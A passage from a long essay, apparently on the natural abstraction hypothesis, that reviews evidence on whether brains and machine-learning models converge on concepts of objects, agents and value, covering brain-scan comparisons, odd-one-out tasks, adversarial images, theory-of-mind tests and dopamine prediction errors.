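Some areas may be easier to predict just because their signals are less noisy. Researchers can correct for this by dividing a model's score by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could achieve on such noisy data. Ryskina and colleagues estimated the ceiling from how similarly different people responded to the same sentence or picture. After this correction, the correlation between an area's consistency and the models' scores was 0.46 for sentences, 0.63 for word clouds and 0.02 for pictures. These correlations do not measure how close the models come to the ceiling.

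One of the most consistent regions, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded less to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Even there, the models predicted the more consistent blocks better, regardless of how strongly the blocks responded to language. The match therefore isn't confined to the brain's language areas. It also doesn't depend entirely on the fitted weights. Ryskina and colleagues compared the distances between the 180 concepts in each model with those in the brain, and every model matched the brain better than it did after they shuffled the concepts.

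The study's design weakens the evidence that the match reflects concepts independent of language. Every picture appeared beside the concept's word, and participants were asked to think about that word's meaning. An area could therefore respond consistently across the formats because people were reading the same word each time. The researchers who made the scans also chose the concepts using text. They grouped English words by how people use them in writing, then named the groups. Language models learn from the same kind of information.

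In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) asked whether the match extends across languages. They used three models with the same basic design, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. Each model processed *The Little Prince* in its own language, and the researchers aligned 1,649 sentences across the three versions.

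One study used half the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's representations with another's, then tested it on the other half. Unlike a fitted linear map, a rotation cannot hide differences by rescaling features. The correlation between trained models was higher than between untrained copies by 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last layer. The models share structure that they learned separately, but these increases are small, and most of what each model represents about a sentence does not line up under a rotation.

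The brain scans came from more than 100 people who had listened to the book in their native language. Zada and colleagues fitted the English model to the brain activity of an English listener, then used it to predict activity during a held-out part of the story. They compared this prediction with the average activity of Chinese or French listeners during the same sentences. The prediction matched in most of the brain areas where it matched for other English listeners, and only slightly less closely. The main differences were in areas that process the sounds of speech. The researchers had removed the effects of loudness, speaking rate and head movement.

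A model that had never processed a word of Chinese contained information that helped predict Chinese listeners' brain activity. Zada and colleagues report correlations without scaling them by a noise ceiling, so it is hard to tell how much of the predictable activity the model captured. They also acknowledge that they used a single children's book, in professional translations written to preserve its meaning. An untranslatable pun or a local custom would have been a harder test.

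### Giving a network a brain-like first stage

Engineers can also work in the other direction, by giving a network the early circuits of a brain and looking for effects at higher levels. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of the first visual area, made of edge detectors with noisy responses, at the front of several image classifiers and trained only the later stages. The new networks still classified ordinary photographs well and were much harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image.

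People are also hard to fool in this way, so the networks' behaviour became more human in one respect, but that doesn't establish that their later stages formed more human concepts. Feather and colleagues made images that a network could not distinguish from a photograph, and found that a network's resistance to deliberate changes to images was a poor guide to whether people could recognise the images they had made. The change to the networks was also fairly mild, because image classifiers usually learn edge detectors of their own.

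A better test of dependence would be to train two networks that are identical except that one has a brain-like first stage, then compare how their late layers arrange a large set of objects. If the arrangement in the network with the brain-like stage were closer to people's, that would be evidence that early circuits shape concepts. Resistance to altered images is evidence only that early circuits affect which details a classifier relies on.

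### Concepts borrowed from people

The main objection to using language models as evidence is that they learn from text that people wrote. GPT-2 never saw a tree, but its training text came from people who had, and who already grouped a birch, a bonsai and a row of poplars under one word. The model only had to learn how they use that word, so if its concept of a tree matches theirs, the match isn't independent evidence that concepts converge.

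Suppose someone thinks the concept "tree" is equally likely to be natural, meaning that most capable minds would form it, or peculiar to humans. A model trained on human text would probably learn the concept either way, perhaps with probability 0.95 if it is natural and 0.90 if it is not. Finding the concept in that model would raise the probability that it is natural only from 0.5 to 0.51. Now suppose a system that had learned nothing from people would form the concept with probability 0.6 if it is natural and 0.1 if it is not. Finding the concept in that system would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.86.

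The objection applies equally to vision models that learn from human photographs. Bosch and colleagues note that even training methods that don't use labels are often designed to produce representations that suit human tasks. The objection also applies to blind people's knowledge of colour, which ultimately comes from people who can see.

Zada and colleagues can partly reply that their three models learned from different languages, so the models cannot have agreed by copying the same sentences. They suggest that speakers of different languages form similar concepts because they live in a shared world and have similar needs. For example, nearly every society has parents, so speakers of nearly every language need a way to talk about them.

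But English, Chinese and French speakers share human bodies and human families as well as a world, and comparing the three models cannot separate these causes. Zada and colleagues point out that the topics people write about online may affect how similar languages appear. They also found signs of the languages' own histories. When they fed translations of the story in 57 other languages to a single multilingual model, the representations most like those for English best predicted English listeners' brain activity. Representations from Germanic languages predicted it particularly well.

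Another reply is that people's words have to fit the world fairly well, or they would be useless. That is a reasonable argument for natural abstractions, but it rests on people's success with their own concepts. A language model that learns those concepts from people adds little evidence.

A clean test would need data that people had neither written nor selected, such as years of sound from microphones on a coral reef. The system would learn by predicting the next moment of sound, and its designers would not keep adjusting it to make it look human. They would also need to specify in advance which concepts they expected to find, such as "individual animal", and how they would recognise them. Otherwise they could search a large network until they found something that resembled a human concept.

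Some existing experiments meet part of this standard. Mahner and colleagues found dimensions in many vision models that also help to predict activity in the brains of macaques, which learn nothing from human text. But macaques are related to humans, and the models had learned from photographs taken by humans. Wang, Morris and colleagues trained a network on simulated sensations, without text or photographs, but its world contained little besides places, so it could not have formed a concept like "animal".

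### Shared concepts without shared circuits

The objection about human text is much weaker against the claim that concepts don't depend on low-level circuits. Even if a language model takes its concept of a tree entirely from people, it acquires the concept without edge detectors, so the learner itself doesn't need them. Edge detectors aren't enough either. Nearly all the networks that Cadena and colleagues compared matched the first visual area well, but only some matched a later area much better than an untrained network did.

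Shared circuits are weak evidence of shared concepts if systems without those circuits are almost as likely to have the concepts. Suppose a system with edge detectors has a 0.60 probability of sharing the human concept of a tree, and a system without them has a 0.55 probability. If half of all systems have edge detectors, the probability for a system we know nothing about is 0.575. Learning that it has edge detectors raises this only to 0.60.

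The finer structure of a concept depends more on the senses, as the ratings of birds suggest. A machine that learned about the world through sonar might recognise trees as a group but rate a birch in leaf as more like a hedge than like the same birch in winter. It might correctly interpret a request to protect the trees, but plant something unexpected when asked to replace a dead tree with a similar one.

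A concept may also need certain circuits to form, even if minds without those circuits can learn it later. People who could see colours named red, and blind people and language models could then learn about it from them. A mind that developed without human teachers would have to form its concepts from its own senses, so a language model's ability to learn about red without eyes is weak evidence that such a mind could do the same.

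## Objects and agents as concepts

A person can pick out an object and keep track of it without knowing what kind of object it is. Someone who has never seen a garlic press can watch one slide along a counter, pass behind a kettle and come out the other side, and understand that it is the same object throughout. Conversely, an image classifier can correctly label a photograph "garlic press" without representing where the press ends and the counter begins, or whether the picture contains one press or two.

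Having the concept of an object can mean picking out a bounded thing that persists, or knowing its category. The best theoretical argument for convergence is about bounded things, while most comparisons between people and machines are about categories.

### Why treat an apple as one thing

A few numbers can stand in for all of an apple's atoms because the atoms move together. For example, in a film of 100 marked points over 1,000 frames, listing both coordinates of every point in every frame takes 200,000 numbers. But if all the points lie on one rigid, flat shape, an observer can record the shape once with 200 numbers, then its position and angle with three numbers per frame, for a total of 3,200.

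If half the points lie on a playing card and the other half on a coin sliding in a different direction, the observer needs two shapes and two sets of movements, or 6,200 numbers. Grouping the left half of the card with the left half of the coin doesn't shorten the description, because no single position and angle describes how both move. The shortest description puts the boundaries between things that move separately. It also treats each thing as the same thing from one frame to the next, because the observer can then record its shape only once.

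The saving depends on movement. If nothing in the film moves, 200 numbers describe all of it, however the observer groups the points. Human infants also seem to rely on movement to group parts into objects. In *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants later looked longer at a broken rod than at a whole one, as though the broken one was new to them. When the rod had stayed still, they showed no such preference.

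Chicks also perceive partly hidden objects as whole. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) raised newly hatched chicks with a cardboard triangle, which the chicks treated as a companion. Given a choice, they preferred a partly covered triangle to separate fragments of one. Nobody had taught them this with words or photographs. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, but both may have inherited this ability from their common ancestor.

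The argument should apply to any mind, whatever its senses, that has to predict or move among solid, lasting things and lacks the capacity to track every part of them. It is weaker for a mind that deals mainly with smoke, currents or smells, which have no stable shape to record. The argument also doesn't determine the scale at which a mind picks out objects. An apple, its stalk and a full fruit bowl each hold together when moved. A person usually treats the apple as the unit because people pick up and eat apples, while an ant might have more use for the stalk.

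A category saves effort in a different way, by reusing one description for many things. Once a mind knows that apples are edible and bruise easily, it needn't learn this again for each apple. But strawberries can be grouped with cherries as fruit or with fire engines as red things, and which grouping is more useful depends on what the mind is trying to predict. Compression is therefore a much stronger reason to expect minds to agree on where one thing ends and another begins than on which things belong together.

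### Which one doesn't belong

One way to learn how people group objects is to show them three and ask which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two early commercial models and compared their answers with those of 12,340 people who had judged photographs of the objects. ChatGPT-3.5 received written definitions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

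The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so Du and colleagues used 4.7 million of them and fitted a simpler description to the answers. It gives each object a weight of zero or more on a number of dimensions. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. The probability that someone pairs objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is then

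*P* = e^*sᵢⱼ* / (e^*sᵢⱼ* + e^*sᵢₖ* + e^*sⱼₖ*)

Suppose the only overlap between a strawberry, a fire engine and a piano is a "red" dimension on which the strawberry and the fire engine each have a weight of 1. Their similarity is 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the piano is the odd one out with probability 2.72/4.72, or about 58%. Without the "red" dimension, each object has a one in three chance of being the odd one out.

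Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that other researchers had found in people. In the text model, 31 dimensions had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 in the multimodal model. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things. The models had some narrower categories that people did not, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats.

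A system may still be able to make a distinction when the corresponding dimension is missing. People can tell vegetables from nuts, but in this task they may treat both as food. The text model lacks colour dimensions partly because it received a general definition of each object rather than a description of the photograph that people saw. A definition of "car" doesn't include the fact that the one in the photograph is red. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions brought the text model's choices closer to people's.

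The multimodal model received the photographs and still had no dimensions for particular colours, so missing information doesn't fully explain the difference. The difference also seems to extend beyond this task. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them.

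The dimensions capture categories more clearly than colours. Du and colleagues tested whether the dimensions placed objects from the same category close together, using 18 broad categories such as animals and vehicles. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average was correct 87.1% of the time with the human dimensions, 83.4% with the text-only model's and 78.3% with the multimodal model's, compared with about 10% for guessing. The text-only model did slightly better than the multimodal one, so learning broad object categories doesn't seem to require anything like a visual system.

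The agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. In Qwen2-VL, an open model that processes both images and text, the similarities implied by the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while the similarities between its internal responses to the pictures correlated at only 0.42. Those internal responses came from the model's image-processing part, before the language part ran. The human-like grouping may therefore come largely from the language part, which learned from text that people wrote.

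Comparisons with the brain also depend on the method. Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which was also used in the comparison of 630 models. When they compared patterns of similarity, the text model reached about 60% of the human dimensions' score, and the multimodal model about 85%. When they fitted the dimensions to the scans, the text model reached 90% and the multimodal model nearly matched the human dimensions. Fitting can compensate for differences in how much weight models and people give each dimension, so the first comparison is a better test of whether the models group objects as people do.

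### The same answer for different reasons

Two systems can choose the same odd one out for different reasons. Shown a parrot, a canary and a spanner, one might reject the spanner because it isn't an animal and the other because it is grey. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) looks for such differences by extracting comparable dimensions from people and an image-recognition network. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were mostly visual or a mixture of the two.

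One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent "animal" but also responded to cages and wire mesh. Cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, so training on photographs alone does little to make a network separate the animal from its enclosure. The visual bias was smaller in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, which usually mention a tiger but not the fence around it.

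A network with a mixture of this kind has failed to pick out the object as much as it has failed to categorise it. A photograph doesn't show that the tiger can walk away while the fence stays put. Video of the tiger moving would provide evidence that the two are separate, so networks trained on video might form a cleaner "animal" dimension than networks trained on stills.

Agreement is weaker still when the task concerns what things are made of. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people chose the same odd one out among pictures of materials 47% of the time, against 33% by chance. The model's choices were more consistent with one another than people's were, so random errors by the model are unlikely to explain its disagreement with people. But people often disagree with each other on such tasks too, and the 47% figure is harder to interpret without knowing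 how often two people would agree.

### Dogs, fish and lizards

Human categories form a hierarchy. A spaniel is a dog, and dogs and fish are both animals even though they look nothing alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested vision models on three versions of the odd-one-out task. The first used pictures from widely different categories, the second used pictures from a single category, and the third tested whether the model could find the boundary between two categories.

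| Task | Models before extra training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Widely different categories | 36% to 57% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46% to 63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70% to 94% | 89% |

Chance is again 33%, so the worst model, a standard classifier, was close to guessing on the broadest comparisons. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which can share their texture, colour or background. Most models trained on labels or captions did very well at category boundaries, where the labels and captions supply much of the answer. Labels such as "iguana" and "fern" separate the two pictures but don't show which one belongs with a dog.

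Larger and more recent models have not closed the gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, and found that both did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better. Training on photographs chosen to reflect what people encounter didn't close the gap either.

The shared object dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in many vision models don't prevent this kind of error. A model can have such a dimension and still place a picture of a lizard nearer to a fern than to a fish, if texture and colour affect the placement more.

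Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, used it to produce a large set of artificial judgements, and trained other models on those. All the models improved, scoring between 66% and 69% on the broadest comparisons. These scores are higher than the agreement among people because the correct answer was the majority's choice. If 60% of people agreed on each comparison, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%, while the average person would score 60%.

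The retrained models also became much more like one another, but they had all learned from the same imitation of human judgement. Anyone who measured only the finished models might mistake this similarity for convergence on the structure of the world.

Another effect of the retraining is more encouraging for natural abstractions. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the models became better at classifying new pictures after a single example of each class. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. If human categories were just a human convention, there would be less reason for them to help with flowers, birds and landscapes. But people also chose the classes in those tests, so the improvement shows that the human hierarchy is useful for tasks people set. It might be less useful for other tasks, such as sorting plants by how they scatter radar.

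### Agreement on ordinary pictures only

All these comparisons use photographs that nobody took or selected to expose a disagreement. An adversarial image, such as the barely altered picture of an apple that a classifier labels a toaster, is made to expose one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute such errors to a slight mismatch between how people classify images and how networks learn to. People and networks agree on most pictures, and an attacker searches for the exceptions.

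Arithmetic explains part of why such small changes work. The pictures in a common test set are 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is 3,072 numbers. A classifier might compute its score for "toaster" as a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker may change each number by up to 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. Raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering the rest increases the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically alter the score by √3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.17.

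To some extent, the same thing happens in real networks, though they are more complicated than one weighted sum. The example also shows why a classifier can agree with people on noisy or blurred pictures but fail badly against an attacker. Random noise almost never shifts a picture in the one direction in which thousands of tiny changes add up.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that an image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs, but doesn't affect people the same way. The networks must therefore share some of the features that the attack exploits. Since two networks can converge on something that isn't a human concept, their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they agree with people.

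Texture bias is a more visible mismatch. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. When shown a cat shape with elephant skin, people usually answer "cat" and standard image classifiers usually answer "elephant". In ordinary photographs, an elephant's shape and skin appear together, so it is impossible to tell from a network's accuracy which one it uses.

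Changing the training images can reduce the bias toward texture. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the original textures in pictures with the styles of random paintings, and a network trained on the altered pictures relied much more on shape. Texture had been an easy way to classify the original photographs, but it no longer worked on the altered ones. Shape is closer to what defines a bounded thing, so this is some evidence that the right training can make networks represent objects more as people do. It is also evidence that ordinary training doesn't do so.

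### A more human-looking way to fail

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to supply it through the network's input. A person rarely sees an object as one sharp, still image, because the eyes are always moving slightly and vision is blurry outside the centre. The researchers therefore gave their classifier four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. An alteration that works only on fine detail disappears in the coarser copies.

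Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a small classifier on each of several layers, including some in the middle of the network, and combined their predictions in a way that stopped any one layer from dominating. An attack that makes the final layer label a dog as a car leaves many dog-like features in earlier layers. To change the combined prediction, an attacker would have to change the predictions from several layers at once.

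The network seemed to resist attacks well. Under a standard set of attacks, it still classified about 72% of pictures correctly on a test set with ten classes and about 48% on one with a hundred. The changes that did fool it often made sense to people. For example, an attack had to add a dark outline to a cloud to make the network classify it as a mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be hard to attack if the attacks that fool it usually look meaningful to people.

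Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) soon refuted that proposal in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the network with the published code and measured accuracies of 62% and 48% under the standard attacks, but only 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to this defence. Such attacks change a picture step by step in the direction that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The random noise and the method of combining layers had made that direction hard to find, so the standard attacks failed to find successful alterations that were close by.

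Some of the new alterations looked meaningful and others did not. Fooling a robust classifier often requires human-readable changes, but Zhang and colleagues point out that finding such changes doesn't prove a classifier is robust. The readable changes are evidence that the network had learned some features that people use. They don't rule out that it had also learned features people don't use, and a stronger attack found such features.

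Checking for disagreement is easy to get wrong. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted. Fort found the bug, and the corrected attacks still defeated most of the defence.

The multi-resolution network is therefore weaker evidence for human-like concepts than it first appeared. No one has shown that processing images at several resolutions is enough to make a machine's concept of a mountain match a person's in every case.

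### What the concept of an agent predicts

An agent is a thing whose behaviour an observer can explain by its goals. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way they press against it and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet, but if a wall separates them he climbs over it or finds a way round. Someone who knows Romeo's goal can predict that he will reach the same end by different means.

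The concept of an agent saves effort much as the concept of an object does. A cyclist on her way home might find any of ten junctions closed, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of closures. An observer could predict her route by memorising one for each combination, or by learning the map and working out the route from the fact that she is trying to get home. The second method would also let the observer predict what she would do if a new road opened.

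Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do when it is mistaken. If a cyclist hasn't heard that the bridge on her route is closed, she will still ride to it. To predict this, an observer has to represent what she believes about the roads separately from what the observer knows about them. Psychologists test for this ability with false-belief tasks. In a typical one, a child hears a story in which Max puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and his mother then moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands that Max will look in the drawer can represent a belief that the child knows to be false.

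The concept of an agent has less clear boundaries than that of a solid object. A thermostat reaches the same temperature by different means in summer and winter, and a plant grows around an obstacle towards the light. Two minds could both use goals to predict people and still disagree about whether a thermostat has any. An observer that could easily simulate every cell in the cyclist's body would also have less need to use her goals to predict her, although very few minds would have enough computing power to do that.

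### Movement without a goal

Brains contain cells that respond to living movement. In the early 1970s the psychologist Gunnar Johansson fixed small lights to an actor's joints and filmed him in the dark. A still frame looks like scattered dots, but as soon as the dots move, people see someone walking. Oram and Perrett (1994) recorded from neurons in the macaque superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. Some neurons that responded to a walking body also responded to the moving lights alone.

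A neuron that responds to the pattern of a walker's moving joints doesn't need to represent the walker's goal. People move their joints in nearly the same way whether they are walking to the shops or on a treadmill, but only the person going to the shops is trying to reach a destination and would take a detour if a street were closed.

Newly hatched chicks can detect living movement without understanding much about the animal that is moving. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) raised chicks in the dark and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred a pattern that moved like a hen to one that moved rigidly or at random, but they were just as attracted to a pattern that moved like a cat. This preference helps a chick find something alive to follow, which in a farmyard is usually its mother. It evidently doesn't depend on recognising the animal's goals, since cats prey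 on chicks.

People can also perceive goals without seeing a living body move. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. All but one described at least part of it in terms of living beings, often describing the large triangle as a bully chasing the other two. The shapes had no joints, and people inferred their goals from how each one moved in response to the others.

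So a system can detect living movement without inferring goals, and vice versa. The detector may still help an infant learn about agents by directing its attention to things that have goals. A mind could get the same help from other clues, such as which objects start moving without a push.

### Keeping track of what others know

Neurons that track beliefs are closer to the concept of an agent. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in patients who listened to short stories about what people knew. The researchers could predict whether another person's belief was true or false from the activity of some neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. These neurons also distinguished other people's beliefs from the patient's own.

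This is good evidence that human brains represent beliefs separately from facts, but it is a finding about one species. Ravens provide a comparison with a much more distant relative. They hide food and steal from one another's stores, so it helps them to know who is watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) let ravens look through a peephole into another room. Later, each bird hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. Although no other raven was there, the birds were as guarded with the peephole open as they were with a visible rival, and less guarded when it was closed.

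The ravens had no rival to look at, so they couldn't have been reacting to its gaze. They seem to have worked out what another bird could see, which is an important part of understanding agents, though it falls short of representing a false belief. Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, so the two groups probably didn't need the same large-scale wiring to develop this ability. But ravens and primates did face similar problems, since both live among rivals that can learn from what they see.

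Language models can often answer questions about false beliefs. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story and several controls in which the character knew the truth. A model passed a task only if it answered every version correctly. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman (2023) had shown that the earlier GPT-3.5's success was fragile. When he changed an opaque container to a transparent one, so that the character could see what was inside, the model still answered as though she would believe the misleading label.

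A correct answer about a belief is also less useful if it doesn't lead to a correct prediction. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Gu and colleagues, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that, unknown to her, has gone mouldy. Most of the models answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for it. By the definition used here, a system that can report what someone believes but doesn't use it to predict what they do has only part of the concept of an agent.

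In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model answers questions about what characters in simple stories believe. In each story, two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found that the model marks each character, object and state with an internal label for its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these labels to find and retrieve the matching state. If the story says that one character can see the other, another label links the two, and the model updates the observer's belief.

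This is a real mechanism for separating what a character believes from what is true. It is unknown whether it resembles the activity that Jamali and colleagues recorded, because a brain and a language model can give similar answers while storing beliefs in different formats. A person listening to a story can't look back over the exact words as a language model can, so the brain probably has to store a character's belief in some other way.

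Models do worse when they have to extract social information from a scene themselves. *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* (Garcia et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models with people's brain activity and their ratings of short videos. Many vision models predicted ratings of the scenery about as well as the data allowed, but predicted ratings of actions and social interactions poorly. Language models given captions written by people predicted these ratings better, but the caption writers had already watched the videos and put the relevant actions into words.

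### Which concept has the better evidence

The evidence for convergence is strongest for bounded, persisting objects. It is clear why many minds should find them useful, and infants and chicks both represent such objects before anyone could have taught them to. For object categories, people and models agree well on familiar groups such as food and vehicles, less well on how those groups fit together, and poorly on images designed to make people and models disagree. The machine evidence is also weakened by the fact that the models were trained on text and photographs produced by people.

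A similar argument from compression supports the concept of an agent, but the independent evidence is thinner. Ravens probably provide the best evidence. Language models' scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models learn from stories full of explicit statements about what characters want and believe.

Very little of this evidence comes from shared low-level circuits. ChatGPT-3.5 sorted objects into human categories without edge detectors, and language models track beliefs in stories without a detector for living movement. *MAME*, an experiment that uses people's responses to find images they can't tell apart, found closer agreement between people and networks on high-level features than on low-level ones. That fits poorly with Feather and colleagues' finding that metamers from the late stages of networks were unrecognisable to people, so which level agrees more closely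 may depend on the network and the method. But if agreement on objects depended on agreement in early vision, it would be hard for high-level agreement ever to be closer than low-level agreement.

The strongest case for a low-level circuit contributing to the concept of an agent is the response to living movement, which chicks have at hatching and which may help a young animal learn which things are agents. Even there, the learning rather than the circuit would produce the concept of a goal. A network trained only on uncaptioned film from fixed cameras in a wood could help to distinguish the circuit from the concept. Researchers could look inside it for units that respond to a fox's gait, then show it a scene with a new fence across the fox's usual path. If the network predicted that the fox would go round the fence and that a rolling log would stop against it, it would have something like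 the concept of an agent, with or without those units.

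## Values: shared learning machinery and what is valued

Learning from reward is the mechanism shared by brains and machines that is most closely tied to value. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that influences how other neurons change their connections. The activity of these dopamine neurons closely follows a quantity that computer scientists had already worked out for training machines. If a monkey and a program learn what is good for them by the same rule, it may seem that they could arrive at the same idea of what is good.

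### Learning from surprise

That quantity is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse events turn out than a learner predicted. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give it as

*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at moment *t*, and *V*(*t*) is the total future reward the learner predicts at that moment. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner corrects each prediction by a fraction of the error.

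Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Partway through training, the learner predicts 0.6 while the light is on, and 0 before the light and after the juice. Let *γ* be 1. When the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0, or 0.6. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.6, or 0.4. If the learner corrects its prediction for the light by half the error at the juice, the prediction rises to 0.8, so on the next trial the errors are 0.8 at the light and 0.2 at the juice. After many trials they are 1 and 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

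Recordings from monkeys match this pattern. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they responded to the light instead of to the juice. When the juice was due but didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

This match isn't entirely independent, because data on how animals learn had inspired the algorithm. A later finding is a cleaner case of convergence. AI researchers had discovered that some programs can perform twice as well or better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than the average. In these programs, some units give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones.

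For example, suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A unit's prediction *V* settles where its upward and downward corrections balance. A unit that weights good and bad surprises equally predicts 5, because 10 − *V* = *V*. A unit that gives good surprises three times the weight predicts 7.5, because 3(10 − *V*) = *V*. A unit that gives bad surprises three times the weight predicts 2.5. A reward of 5 is therefore worse than the second unit predicted and better than the third predicted.

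*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in mice given drinks that varied randomly among seven sizes. When the drink was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. Neurons that gave more weight to good surprises also needed a larger drink before their firing rose, as the theory predicts. These findings substantially revised the account of Schultz and colleagues, who had described the neurons' responses as fairly uniform. The evidence for such variety within one brain is weaker, because most of the mice provided too few neurons to analyse separately.

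Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue from experiments with mice that dopamine reflects a search backwards from a reward to its likely cause, and that this signal can look like a prediction error. If they are right, brains and machines share less of their learning rule than the monkey recordings suggest.

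### The same rule for any reward

The rule doesn't restrict what *r* can be, so the sums for the light and the juice come out the same if the reward is warmth, a win at chess or another animal's distress. Schultz and colleagues report that the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. They point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, so other parts of the brain probably keep track of the kind of reward. They also note that the design goals determine the rewards in engineered systems.

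They illustrate this with a simulated creature that learns about coloured blocks. The blue blocks contain the most reward and the red ones the least, so the creature comes to value blue above green and green above red. If the red blocks had contained the most reward instead, the same creature would have learned to prefer red. Similarly, the network that sorted odours into attractive and aversive would have learned whichever labels the odours were given.

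In animals, evolution rather than a designer sets much of what is valued. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution has built many specific cost functions, the measures that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce, so that each animal learns what it needs in its own niche. A squirrel and a person could then learn by the same rule, while the squirrel is rewarded for burying nuts and the person for gaining a friend's approval.

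Finding that two systems both learn from prediction errors is weak evidence that they value the same things. Any system whose rewards come some time after the actions that led to them can benefit from prediction errors, whatever the rewards are. Distributional coding doesn't change this, because a system can predict the full range of possible rewards whether it is rewarded for kindness or for cruelty.

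### Learning, understanding and caring

The claim that two systems share values may mean that they learn from reward in the same way, have the same concept of good, or are both motivated by that concept. Two systems can learn from reward in the same way without having the same concept of good, and they can have the same concept without both being motivated by it.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned from temporal-difference errors, much as monkeys seem to. Its only reward came from the result of the game, and it encountered nothing but dice and counters, so it had no opportunity to form a concept of good that covers kindness or honesty.

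A swindler who sells worthless shares to a widower may have the same concept of good as his victim. He knows that a good adviser would tell the man to keep his savings, and this knowledge helps him sound like one, but it doesn't motivate him to give that advice.

The concept can also form without learning from reward. A language model can learn how people use the word "cruel" by predicting text, before anyone has trained it with rewards.

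The natural abstraction hypothesis is only about which concepts minds learn. If it holds for "good", a capable mind could learn what people mean by the word and use that concept only to predict people. The concept would still help with alignment because, as *Convergence of abstractions* points out, people express their values in human abstractions. But someone would have to connect the concept to what the AI tries to do.

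### How inborn circuits reach learned concepts

Genes determine the circuits for reward and fear, but an animal learns most of its concepts later. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes therefore cannot directly specify most of what people care about.

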